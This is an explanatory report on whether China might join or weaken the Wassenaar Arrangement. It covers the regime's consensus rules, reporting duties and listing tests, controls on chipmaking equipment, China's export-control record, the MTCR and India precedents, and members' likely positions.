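# China and the Wassenaar Arrangement: whether it would join or weaken the regime, and what membership would mean for chip equipment controls

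## What the Wassenaar Arrangement is and how it reaches chipmaking machines

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods, software or technology that can also have military uses. The members agree on a control list, and each requires its exporters to get a licence before shipping a listed item abroad. The group has a small secretariat in Vienna, but it is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of punishing a member that ignores the list.

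China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the members' control list covers some of the machines China most wants, above all those that print the patterns on the most advanced chips. Any member can block any decision, including adding a machine to the list or admitting a new state. As a member, China could therefore stop additions to a list that restricts what it can buy. The open questions are whether China would want a seat or do better by weakening the regime from outside, and how much of the present restriction on chip equipment its membership would affect. Much depends on who writes the list, who turns it into law and who decides on each sale.

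### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The Arrangement grew out of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from 1950 to 1994 to keep strategic goods out of communist countries, including China. By the end COCOM had 17 members and a staff of about 30 working from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. COCOM had known adversaries, and any member could veto another's request to sell them an embargoed item.

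The end of the Cold War left COCOM without its main adversary. According to the short history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), compiled by its secretariat, COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it and build a successor, provisionally called the New Forum. COCOM ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its members kept using its control lists under their own national laws so that there would be no gap in controls. Russia, once COCOM's main target, joined the talks in September 1995 with Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, before the new body had its final name. China, another target, was not among the founders.

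States agreed on the arrangement in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a town near The Hague. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off because the participants could not reach consensus on every point, and they completed the work in July. By then there were 33 founding states, which put the new lists and the exchange of information into effect on 1 November 1996.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states on six continents, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands matter most for chipmaking machines because the leading toolmakers have their headquarters there. South Korea, also a member, buys the tools and makes chips on a vast scale. Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories, is not a member. Russia and Ukraine both remain members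 despite being at war with each other. India was the most recent state to join, in 2017.

### What the founding document commits members to

The members set out their rules in a short document, the Initial Elements, which they adopted in July 1996 and have amended since. Under these rules, the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and is not to impede genuine civil trade. The same section, however, commits members to closer cooperation against military purchases when a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". Members do not have to name that state in Vienna, and each government can decide for itself when an exporter applies for a licence.

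The text of the Wassenaar Arrangement makes the decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of each participating state, under its own law and at its own discretion. This is the sharpest break with COCOM. No member can veto another's export licence or compel another to refuse one. The Netherlands therefore needs no permission from Russia or India to keep a machine out of China. If it decides to sell one, the United States cannot stop the sale through the arrangement and must use pressure or its own law.

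The Arrangement's Initial Elements require consensus for all collective decisions, explicitly including the admission of new participants. A single objection is enough to block the addition of an item to the control list or the removal of one already on it.

NTI, by contrast, says that Wassenaar members, unlike COCOM's, cannot veto changes to the control list. That is hard to reconcile with the founding text, or with NTI's statement on the same page that members decide by consensus. The discretion NTI describes comes later, when a government applies the list to a particular sale.

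The Initial Elements commit participating states to control all listed items, but a footnote records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help them choose what to control. France was once named in the same footnote and asked in 2009 for its name to be removed. The arrangement has no way to enforce its commitments, so a state faces few consequences for making such a reservation.

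### How an item gets onto the list and into law

A change to the control list begins as a proposal to the Experts Group, where members' specialists review the technical text in detail. The wording matters because a wavelength, a tolerance or a definition can determine whether a machine needs a licence. The group sends its recommendations to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in December.

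The 2025 plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December under a Japanese chair. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The changes the chair highlighted do not include chip equipment. South Korea took over as plenary chair for 2026, and the Netherlands kept the chair of the Experts Group. The next plenary is set for December 2026.

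The new list appeared on 5 December 2025, one day after the meeting closed, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on export controls. Molnár called the lists a "public good", open to every interested country regardless of membership. China could therefore copy any entry into its own law without joining or asking permission.

At this stage nothing has changed for any exporter, because the list has no legal force until governments write it into their own rules, which takes longer. The United States puts Wassenaar dual-use items on its Commerce Control List and gives national security as the reason for control, according to an archived American guidance page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

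The European Union's procedure is more roundabout. The EU is not itself a member of the Arrangement, but all of its 27 member states except Cyprus are. The European Commission transfers the agreed changes into Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which binds all 27. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of this power between September 2021 and December 2025. Six revised the list of items, and the seventh removed Russia from the destinations to which EU exporters could ship under general authorisations.

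In the latest round, a change agreed in Vienna in early December 2025 took more than eleven months to become EU law. The Commission announced on 14 September 2026 that it was carrying out decisions from 2025, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The regulation took effect on 20 November 2026, only weeks before the next plenary.

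Although this process is slow, the common text has wide influence. Most items on national control lists come from multilaterally agreed lists that have existed for decades, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018). Exporters in Japan and Germany therefore face nearly the same description of the same machine. A listing requires an exporter to ask its government for permission, which the two governments may decide differently.

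### What members tell each other about sales

Member governments can make different licensing decisions, so they need to know what the others have done. The Initial Elements provide for confidential reports on exports to states outside the Arrangement. China is not a member, so these reports cover licences for China.

How much members report depends on which list an item is on. The dual-use list has an annex called the Sensitive List, which contains a smaller Very Sensitive List. For other items on the dual-use list, members report licence refusals twice a year in aggregate, giving the item, the destination, the number of licences denied and the reason. The standard content does not include the buyer's name. For items on the two sensitive lists, members report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, and the standard content includes the consignee, the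 end user and the stated use. Members also report the licences they grant for these items, in twice-yearly totals.

Another rule covers undercutting, where one member approves a sale that another has refused. If the Netherlands refuses a licence for a Sensitive List item to a Chinese buyer, and Japan approves an essentially identical transaction within the next three years, Japan must notify all the other members, again within 60 days. Japan need not consult the Netherlands beforehand or refuse the sale itself. The notice makes the undercutting visible to other governments, and any restraint it produces comes from embarrassment or direct contact between governments.

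Under a footnote, the undercut notice applies only to items on the two sensitive lists. If a machine is only on the basic list, the other members would see a refusal in the half-yearly figures but would not be notified if another member approved the same sale.

### The tests for listing an item

Members have agreed that an item belongs on the dual-use list only if it is a major or key element in the development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A chipmaking machine is not a weapon, so the case for listing it has to rest on the chips it makes and the military systems that use them.

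Members should then consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item from suppliers outside the participating states. If they can, the members' own firms lose sales under a control that does little to keep the item from buyers. Members should also consider whether governments can control exports of the item effectively, which is easier for a large machine made in a few factories than for a component that fits in a suitcase. It must also be possible to describe the item clearly and objectively, so that a customs officer and a manufacturer interpret the entry the same way. Finally, an item that another regime already controls should not normally go on the Wassenaar list as well.

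Negotiators weigh these considerations without a scoring system. How they apply to chip equipment depends on what the machines do and who can make them.

### The machines and their makers

A chip is a stack of very thin patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make one layer, a deposition machine first covers the wafer with a film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, sometimes only a few atoms thick. The wafer then gets a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it through a mask, a kind of stencil. A chemical developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the exposed film, usually with plasma made from a reactive gas. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, with cleaning and inspection in between. A weakness at any step spoils the chip, so a country that wants to make advanced chips on its own needs all of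 these machines.

Lithography gets the most attention because it determines the smallest detail a factory can print in one exposure. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer detail. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They pass it through a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called DUV immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. A laser produces the light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma tens of thousands of times a second.

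A factory with DUV immersion machines can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by splitting one layer into several exposures, so DUV and EUV machines differ less in what they can produce than their wavelengths suggest. Using several exposures takes longer, requires extra etching and deposition steps, and produces a larger share of faulty chips. But it is the obvious method for a chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines, which makes DUV immersion machines, and good etching and deposition tools, more valuable to China than their age would suggest.

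Firms in three participating states dominate the trade:

| Machine | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | none | none |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML | Nikon | none |
| Etching | none | Tokyo Electron | Lam Research, Applied Materials |
| Deposition | ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Inspection and measurement | ASML | Lasertec, Hitachi High-Tech | KLA |

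The supply chain also ties these countries together. ASML's EUV machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms, and light-source technology from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary.

An EUV machine meets the listing tests about as well as any civilian product could. Only one company sells it, and that company is based in a participating state. The machine fills a room and needs the maker's engineers to install it, so smuggling one is hardly practical. Its wavelength provides an unambiguous specification. Etching and deposition tools meet the tests less well. Chinese firms such as AMEC and Naura already sell them, and their products count as foreign availability as long as China stays outside the arrangement. It is also harder to find a single number that separates tools for advanced chips from tools for ordinary ones.

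The Wassenaar control list covers EUV lithography machines, but DUV immersion machines generally don't meet its resolution threshold. Countries have added much of the other controlled chip equipment to their national laws without first adding it to the Wassenaar list, because Russia has been blocking additions. *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, an article by the Dutch technology network Holland High Tech, gives the blockade as the reason for the EU's action.

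The annex that lists the EU's controlled items includes both items agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and items the EU added without such agreement. The November 2026 update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers under heading 3B501, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB. In that code, 3 stands for electronics and B for production equipment. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a client alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the 5 marks the "500 series", which the EU introduced in 2025 for emerging technologies that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. The European Commission refers to commitments by EU countries, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control additional items uniformly. Both kinds of entry place the same duty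 on EU exporters, but only those from the agreed list needed Russia's consent.

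## How a state is admitted and where China stands

The Wassenaar Arrangement admits states by consensus, so any of its 42 members can block an applicant. Members keep their deliberations confidential, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page, so outsiders may never learn who blocked an applicant or why. Nine states have joined since the founding: Slovenia, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and South Africa in 2004 and 2005, Mexico in 2012, and India in 2017.

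### What an applicant has to show

An appendix to the founding document lists the factors that members weigh. The first two are whether the state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, and whether it has used the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls. Members added the second factor in December 2003. They also consider the state's non-proliferation policies, including its adherence to the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to the guidelines of the other export control regimes. The last factor is whether the state has "fully effective export controls".

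A summary that members agreed in 1998 presents most of these as things a state "must" do to be admitted. The appendix treats them more loosely, as factors to consider, among others, in judging whether a state can contribute to the arrangement's purposes. Meeting all of them therefore doesn't entitle a state to join, and members can admit a state that falls short on one.

Since 2014 the Wassenaar Arrangement has also had guidelines on what an applicant should put in its dossier. The dossier should state which listed goods the country makes, how many export licences it has issued in recent years and for which destinations. It should also explain how the country updates its lists, checks for diversion and punishes violations. Members then judge the application at their own discretion. There is no observer status, so a state cannot attend meetings before it is admitted.

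### How China measures up

China meets the first criterion. It is the world's largest exporter of goods, and *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012), a study published by the British government, lists eleven Chinese companies authorised to trade in arms.

The second criterion is only whether a state has used the Wassenaar lists as a reference. For weapons, China published a control list of military products in 2002, and analysts have differed on how well it matches. *China's Export Controls*, a 2005 article from the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, found that the list covered most Wassenaar items but in far broader categories and vaguer terms. Chinese firms could exploit the vagueness to avoid responsibility for a sale. Huang called China's controls almost identical to the Wassenaar munitions list. The two assessments are compatible on coverage, but the 2005 article also examined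 precision, which matters when a licensing officer must decide whether a particular product is on the list.

The larger gap was in dual-use goods, the part of the list that includes chip equipment. According to Huang, a 2002 amendment to China's regulations adopted only parts of the Wassenaar dual-use list. The combined index that took effect in January 2010 covered nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related goods, which the other three regimes control. Chinese officials said at the time that a new dual-use list would follow in late 2012.

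China has since narrowed this gap. In 2020 it adopted the Export Control Law, an overarching statute of the kind officials had been drafting in 2005. New regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024, along with a unified control list. Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su write in an April 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that these measures made China's lists more detailed and brought them closer to Wassenaar's. China's justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the items it controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list.

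China also controls many items that Wassenaar does not, especially critical minerals. Maletta and Su note that some of these are not generally considered dual-use. The criterion does not forbid extra controls, and the United States and the EU have many of their own. A sceptical member could still argue that a government that adds items in response to a tariff is not using Wassenaar as its reference.

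On the third criterion, China's formal record is strong. It is a party to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to complete an additional protocol, an agreement that gives international nuclear inspectors more authority. The criterion also calls for adherence to the guidelines and lists of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports, but not for membership. By 2005, the Arms Control Association judged China's missile list virtually identical to the MTCR's and its biological list identical to the Australia Group's. But members can also take "non-proliferation policies" to mean what a state's companies actually ship, and China's record on that has been much weaker.

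### The law and its enforcement

China's export control law has improved more clearly than its enforcement, and the fourth criterion depends on both. In 2005 the law did not recognise brokers, the middlemen who arrange sales, and had no specific rules for sensitive goods passing through China. The 2020 law covers re-export and transit, as Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) explain in a report funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, so China has closed at least one of these gaps on paper.

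The Arms Control Association called enforcement the weakest part of the system. Several agencies had overlapping claims to prosecute violations. The government relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal deals and made little use of checks on buyers before or after a shipment. At Dandong, on the North Korean border, customs officers lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers. China did not publish how many licences it granted or refused, although these figures are among the first items requested in the Wassenaar guidelines. Its first announcement that it had found companies guilty of export control violations came in 2004 and concerned two chemical firms, but it gave no details of the offences or penalties.

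That picture is two decades old, and recent reports describe a state that can police its exporters when it wants to. China is adding enforcement staff and imposing compliance nationwide even though this raises costs for its own firms, according to Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026). In June 2026 the commerce ministry expanded its system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals, according to *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*, by the law firm CMS.

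Both accounts concern minerals and magnets that China wants to hold back for its own reasons. They are evidence that China can control exports, but only weak evidence that it would stop the shipments that worry Wassenaar members. The most pressing current concern is shipments to Russia. China has restricted exports of certain drone technologies because of the war in Ukraine, according to Qiao-Franco and colleagues, but in April 2026 the EU sanctioned companies in China and other countries for supplying Russia with dual-use and military goods.

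Other governments would also find it hard to verify how China applies its rules. Svetlicinii and Wen (2026), in *China’s Export Control of Dual Use Items*, point to flexible national security criteria and the lack of clear thresholds for applying the rules abroad. *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, counts "calibrated discretion and opacity" among the Chinese system's strengths. These traits may well help China in a trade dispute, but they would count against it in a Wassenaar application.

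### Five rounds of talks and a disputed application

*The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records five rounds of dialogue between China and the arrangement, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. The two sides discussed control principles, lists and good practice for exports of arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement's public statement for 2005 names two countries for outreach, South Africa and China, and the plenary that issued it also admitted South Africa.

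The formal dialogue stopped after 2008. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post in February 2026 that Chinese officials had attended regular briefings since then. The source also said that China had "never actually applied for membership" and that an application from China would be treated like any other.

Sources disagree on whether China ever applied. In a June 2026 paper for SIPRI, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta write that China applied to the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. They say the applications stalled because members still had concerns about proliferation, and China then lost interest. They suggest that members might now review the "pending applications".

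The Vienna source's version has better support. In its 2021 white paper (China Daily, *China's Export Controls*, 2021), the Chinese government says that it "officially applied" to the MTCR in 2004, but for Wassenaar it claims only "communication and exchanges". A government keen to appear cooperative would have little reason to leave out a second application. Huang, writing in 2012, also describes Chinese decision-makers as reluctant even to consider applying, because of their experience with the MTCR. Bromley and Maletta give no date for a Wassenaar application. However, the Vienna source is anonymous and the arrangement does not publish a list of applicants, so an application can't be ruled out.

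Qiao-Franco and colleagues write that members "excluded" China from Wassenaar over its exports of sensitive conventional and dual-use technologies. Members were concerned about those exports, but they cannot have formally refused China if it never applied.

### What happened when China applied to the MTCR

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the closest precedent for how Wassenaar members would treat a Chinese application. It also decides by consensus and has many of the same members. It restricts exports of missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and of the parts and technology for making them.

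China had been a prominent missile seller. It transferred M-11 short-range missiles and technology to Pakistan, M-9 missiles to Syria and DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, according to Huang. Chinese officials at first regarded the MTCR as a club of rich states that restricted ballistic missiles, in which China had invested heavily, while its members went on selling combat aircraft. China changed its position under pressure from sanctions. In November 2000 it promised not to help other states develop ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined as those that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, the same figures the MTCR uses. In August 2002 China issued missile export regulations and a control list.

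The regime's chair for 2002–2003, Polish ambassador Mariusz Handzlik, then invited China to take part. China's disarmament ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, wrote in 2004 that his government was ready to consider applying, and China applied that July. In October the members met in Seoul and "failed to reach a consensus". At their next plenary, in Madrid in September 2005, they decided not to take up the question.

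China's written rules already closely matched the regime's, so the objections were to what it exported and how it issued licences. Chinese licensing officials took a very narrow view of which dual-use goods had military uses, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. The United States had repeatedly sanctioned Chinese firms for missile-related help to Iran. It did so again in December 2004, five months after China applied, and the targets included two of China's largest companies, NORINCO and China Great Wall Industry. NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused. To critics, the offer suggested that NORINCO saw export restraint as something to trade for concessions.

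American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress, but that all the other countries agreed China had to do much more to stop sensitive exports. According to Huang, several states blocked China's entry, most notably the United States. China and the regime have held five rounds of dialogue on accession and related issues, but China is still not a member.

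Chinese officials concluded that a regime could ask for legal changes, get them and still keep China out. Members could point to shipments that continued while the application was pending. The members' point matters more for a Wassenaar application, because it means China's 2020 law and 2024 list would not be enough on their own to get China admitted.

### How India got in

India's admission in December 2017 shows how an application can succeed. Japan and France served as co-rapporteurs, the members who guide an application through the preparatory work, according to the Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). France also chaired the plenary that year, and India thanked the French ambassador for facilitating its entry. The plenary of 6 and 7 December reviewed several pending applications and admitted only India. India's ambassador completed the formalities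 on 8 December by exchanging letters with the chair, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017).

India revised its export controls about seven months before it was admitted. On 24 April 2017 it issued a revised version of its national dual-use list, known as SCOMET, which took effect on 1 May. Seair's *India export control in line with Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes a senior Indian diplomat describing the country's controls as in line with the arrangement.

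That interval is misleadingly short, because the groundwork began with India's civil nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2005. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme and to align its dual-use lists with those of the MTCR and the NSG. It later brought an additional protocol into force and joined the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, steps that ORF, an Indian think tank, cited in arguing for India's membership of the regimes. India entered the MTCR in June 2016. It joined Wassenaar twelve years after the nuclear agreement.

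India was admitted without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Wassenaar criteria mention by name. China joined the treaty in 1992, so it meets that criterion better than India does. Members evidently used the criteria to guide a political judgement about India, which had spent years winning over their governments. China has made comparable changes to its law but has no known sponsor.

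### How members might respond to an application

China has no application pending, so any forecast of the members' positions is inference. The most direct evidence that some would welcome China dates from April 2000, when William Reinsch, then the US under secretary of commerce for export administration, told a Senate hearing that some members did not see China as a target of the arrangement and wanted it to join. For the most advanced economies in the group, he said, "China is an important market, not a threat". Reinsch himself thought China had yet to meet international norms on non-proliferation and arms sales. His account of other governments' views was second-hand, and relations with China have worsened a great deal since then.

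The United States would very probably object. It led the resistance to admitting China to the MTCR, and its controls now aim to hold back China's chip industry. The South China Morning Post, citing several unnamed sources, reports that the United States and Japan might strongly oppose admission because it would be a major political victory for Beijing. However, Washington has lost interest in the arrangement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The Trump administration has also bargained over export controls in trade talks with China. It could conceivably drop its objection in exchange for concessions, but that is speculation.

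Japan helped India join, but it has new reasons to keep China out, and it is hard to imagine Japan voting for China now. In January 2026 China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan. On 29 June China put 20 more Japanese entities on its export control list, the third round of such measures in six months.

South Korea is harder to predict. The Vienna source listed it with Russia, the United States and Japan as members that could hold different views, but did not say what South Korea's view was. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory chip factories in China, so Seoul has reason to avoid a public quarrel with Beijing. It also depends on the United States for its defence. It would most likely leave Washington and Tokyo to object.

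European governments would probably split. Some still see China mainly as a market. Bromley and Maletta suggest reopening its applications, though they call this "highly challenging" at present, and their suggestion shows that the idea has respectable support among European specialists. In April 2026, a day after the EU announced sanctions that affected Chinese companies, China put seven EU entities on its control list over arms sales to Taiwan. It later added 14 more. Ukraine also has a vote, and it has reason to oppose admitting a country whose firms supply Russia's arms industry.

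Russia would probably support China. It was among the members more sympathetic to China in the MTCR, and it has often backed China's campaign at the United Nations against what China regards as undue restrictions on peaceful technology. But Russia's support can't override another member's objection.

India could also object. In 2016 it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), of which China is a member. The NSG had still not reached consensus on admitting India when Wassenaar admitted it in 2017. A Chinese application to Wassenaar would give India something to bargain with.

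## Why China might apply and why it has not

China has apparently never applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, even in the mid-2000s, when its relations with the leading members were better than they are now. It could apply in earnest, or apply expecting a refusal so that it could present the regime as discriminatory. If it stays out, it can copy the control list into its own law, work against the regime, or do both, as it does now.

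| Course | What China could gain | What it would risk or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Apply in earnest | A veto over new entries, members' confidential reports, prestige | Disclosure of its arms sales, a refusal, its role as a critic of closed regimes |
| Apply expecting refusal | Support for its complaint of discrimination | Scrutiny of its export record, perhaps without a clear answer |
| Stay out and copy the list | Controls that foreign governments recognise, with no duties to members | Any say in the wording |
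| Stay out and work against the regime | Sympathy from developing countries, pressure on members | Credibility as a supporter of non-proliferation |

### What a seat would give China

The most concrete gain for China would be a say over the control list. Chinese specialists have shown interest in how members revise it. In December 2016 Saferworld, a London-based organisation that works to prevent violent conflict, held a seminar in Beijing with a research institute of China's commerce ministry. The list's revision was among the topics that particularly interested the Chinese side, according to Saferworld's Chinese-language summary, *武器和两用物项转移风险管控国际研讨会* (2017). At a closed session the day before, Chinese nuclear, chemical and missile experts discussed with foreign colleagues why the list covers some widely available goods. Participants at the seminar heard that members adopt only about 30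 to 40 per cent of the changes they propose.

China could use a veto to keep new entries off the control list, but not to remove existing ones. Russia is already blocking additions, so China gets much of the benefit of a veto without joining. If China joined, it would also lose one argument against export controls, because its own chip equipment would no longer count as foreign availability, meaning supply from outside the regime.

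Membership would also give China access to the confidential reports that members exchange on sales to non-members. Beijing could learn which sensitive goods other governments had approved or refused for its neighbours, possibly including Taiwan. It would learn little about its own purchases, because China would no longer be a non-member. Other governments might also report less if China were a member. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American organisation, Russia has tended to treat these exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence. Members that worry about Russia doing this would probably worry about China too.

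China might also apply for the prestige. Haotian Qi of Peking University, in a chapter of the report by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, argues that China's laws, lists and licensing have moved towards international standards. Qi regards this as a real change that supports China's account of itself as a "responsible stakeholder". Admission would show that other governments agree with that account. It would also end an exclusion that, according to the South China Morning Post, people in China see as hostile and humiliating. But China can earn some of this prestige without joining, by improving its controls, and it already belongs to the NSG.

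### Whether membership would open the way to Western technology

China's largest gain from joining would be easier access to foreign technology, if membership brought it. One Chinese account makes that sound plausible. Zhang (2020), in *《瓦森纳协定》调整下中国半导体产业发展的思考*, an article on what the regime's 2019 list changes meant for China's chip industry, described the United States as controlling members' decisions on important exports. Zhang, who worked at an electronics research institute in Beijing, saw the arrangement's basic purpose as keeping advanced technology from countries such as China, North Korea and Iran.

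Zhang also described an "N-2" principle, under which members generally approve chip technology for China only if it is two generations behind the most advanced, and slow licensing widens the gap to three generations or more. The 2019 changes added lithography software and technology for cutting and polishing large silicon wafers. Zhang expected them to hurt China's chip industry, which still relied on imports for its high-end products. China imported $305.55 billion of integrated circuits that year.

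The arrangement's founding document imposes no N-2 rule on outsiders. If it did, China would gain a great deal by joining. A government that chooses to keep China two generations behind could continue to do so after China joined, since members have no duty to license exports to one another. The EU withdrew its general export authorisations for Russia even though Russia was a member.

Membership would also not end the EU's arms embargo on China, which dates from 1989. Participants in the 2016 meetings in Beijing thought the EU was unlikely to lift the embargo soon, because all its member states, then 28, would have to agree.

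Technology may still be part of China's motive for joining such bodies. The Diplomat's late 2021 commentary *How to Jumpstart a Dialogue With China on Arms Control* argued that China's recent steps on export controls probably owed as much to a desire for advanced technology as to good citizenship. It expected China's main interest in the MTCR to be information and technology useful to its space programme. The commentary does not show that membership would provide what China wants, and after years of talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement, Chinese diplomats presumably know that membership guarantees little.

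### What a seat would cost

As a member, China would have to tell the other members, including the United States, Japan and India, about its arms transfers to countries outside the arrangement. Pakistan, the largest buyer of Chinese weapons, is not a member, so China would have to tell India what it was sending to India's main rival.

China might also have to defend its choice of customers. According to NTI, membership requires a national policy against selling arms or sensitive dual-use goods to countries "whose behavior is a cause for concern". The Diplomat's commentary called Wassenaar "likely a bridge too far" for China because of its lucrative arms trade with developing countries, but it mainly argued for bringing China into the MTCR and gave no further evidence for this claim about Wassenaar.

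In practice the condition is loose. Each member decides for itself which countries cause concern, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that membership has not improved Russia's record on exports to unstable regions as expected. China could probably keep most of its customers, but it would have to answer questions about them from governments that now have no forum in which to ask.

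China also risks being refused. The MTCR declined to admit it in 2004, which gave Chinese officials reason to avoid a second rejection. According to a 2015 Saferworld report cited by the South China Morning Post, "Chinese policy elites" thought China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the MTCR had admitted it. On that view, the US veto in the MTCR also keeps China from applying to Wassenaar.

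Joining would also be awkward for China because it tells developing countries that all states should help write the rules on sensitive exports, while Wassenaar's 42 members write theirs in private. In 2022 China's foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM".

China's objections to such groups are older than the dispute over chips. In 2000 Sha Zukang, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, argued that the Australia Group had weakened the authority of the Chemical Weapons Convention by creating a second system alongside it (Zhao 2013, *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes*). That argument does not fully apply to chip equipment, because no universal treaty governs trade in it, but the complaint about who gets to write the control list still does.

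China already accepts this kind of contradiction in the NSG, which is also a limited group that decides by consensus. It justifies taking part by saying that the group should serve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI point out that India and Mexico once suspected the export control regimes of holding back technology and later joined. The principle makes an application embarrassing, but it would hardly stop Beijing if the gains were large.

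Those gains have shrunk as Chinese industry has advanced. The South China Morning Post describes China's military technology as level with the West's and ahead in some areas, citing hypersonic missiles and high-power laser weapons already in service. Chip equipment is an exception, because China still cannot buy the EUV machines it wants. But membership would not oblige the Netherlands to sell them, and China is trying to replace foreign suppliers, which would make foreign licences less useful to it. In another chapter of the report by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, Douglas Fuller describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is helping domestic firms build a semiconductor supply chain that can withstand sanctions.

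### How China's interest faded

Zhao's working paper, published by the Free University of Berlin, traced China's attitude through earlier scholarship and official statements, including the defence white papers China issued from 1998 to 2011. Zhao found that China was willing to join both the MTCR and Wassenaar around 2004 but seemed less keen after the middle of the decade, while placing more emphasis on the United Nations.

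Official papers are weak evidence of what leaders privately wanted. Zhao also counted only three of the five rounds of dialogue that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records, so formal contact continued for at least two years after enthusiasm, by Zhao's account, had begun to decline.

In *Looking In and Looking Out*, Pan (2018), then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, used American, Russian and Chinese perspectives to assess four explanations for China's absence from Wassenaar. Pan concluded that China had been willing to join at various points but could not meet the requirements, grew frustrated, and came to see little benefit in membership as its economy developed. Pan thought the regime was weaker without China and favoured letting it in.

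Pan wrote of China's "repeated failures in obtaining WA membership", but the Vienna diplomat said China never applied. Both could be true if Chinese officials sounded out members informally and got discouraging answers. Pan may instead have meant formal applications, in which case the accounts conflict.

The two studies broadly agree that China was interested in joining around 2004 and that its interest later declined. Both predate most of the American restrictions on chip technology for China. Those restrictions have given Beijing a new reason to want a veto over the control list, but also more reason to distrust the governments that write it.

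### Contacts, but no request to join

China's most authoritative recent statement is a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It describes China as an NSG participant that "actively participates" in revising the group's guidelines and lists. It describes a much more distant relationship with the MTCR, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. China "maintains contacts" with these regimes and encourages them to stay technical and avoid interfering with peaceful uses and normal trade. The passage does not express any wish to join them.

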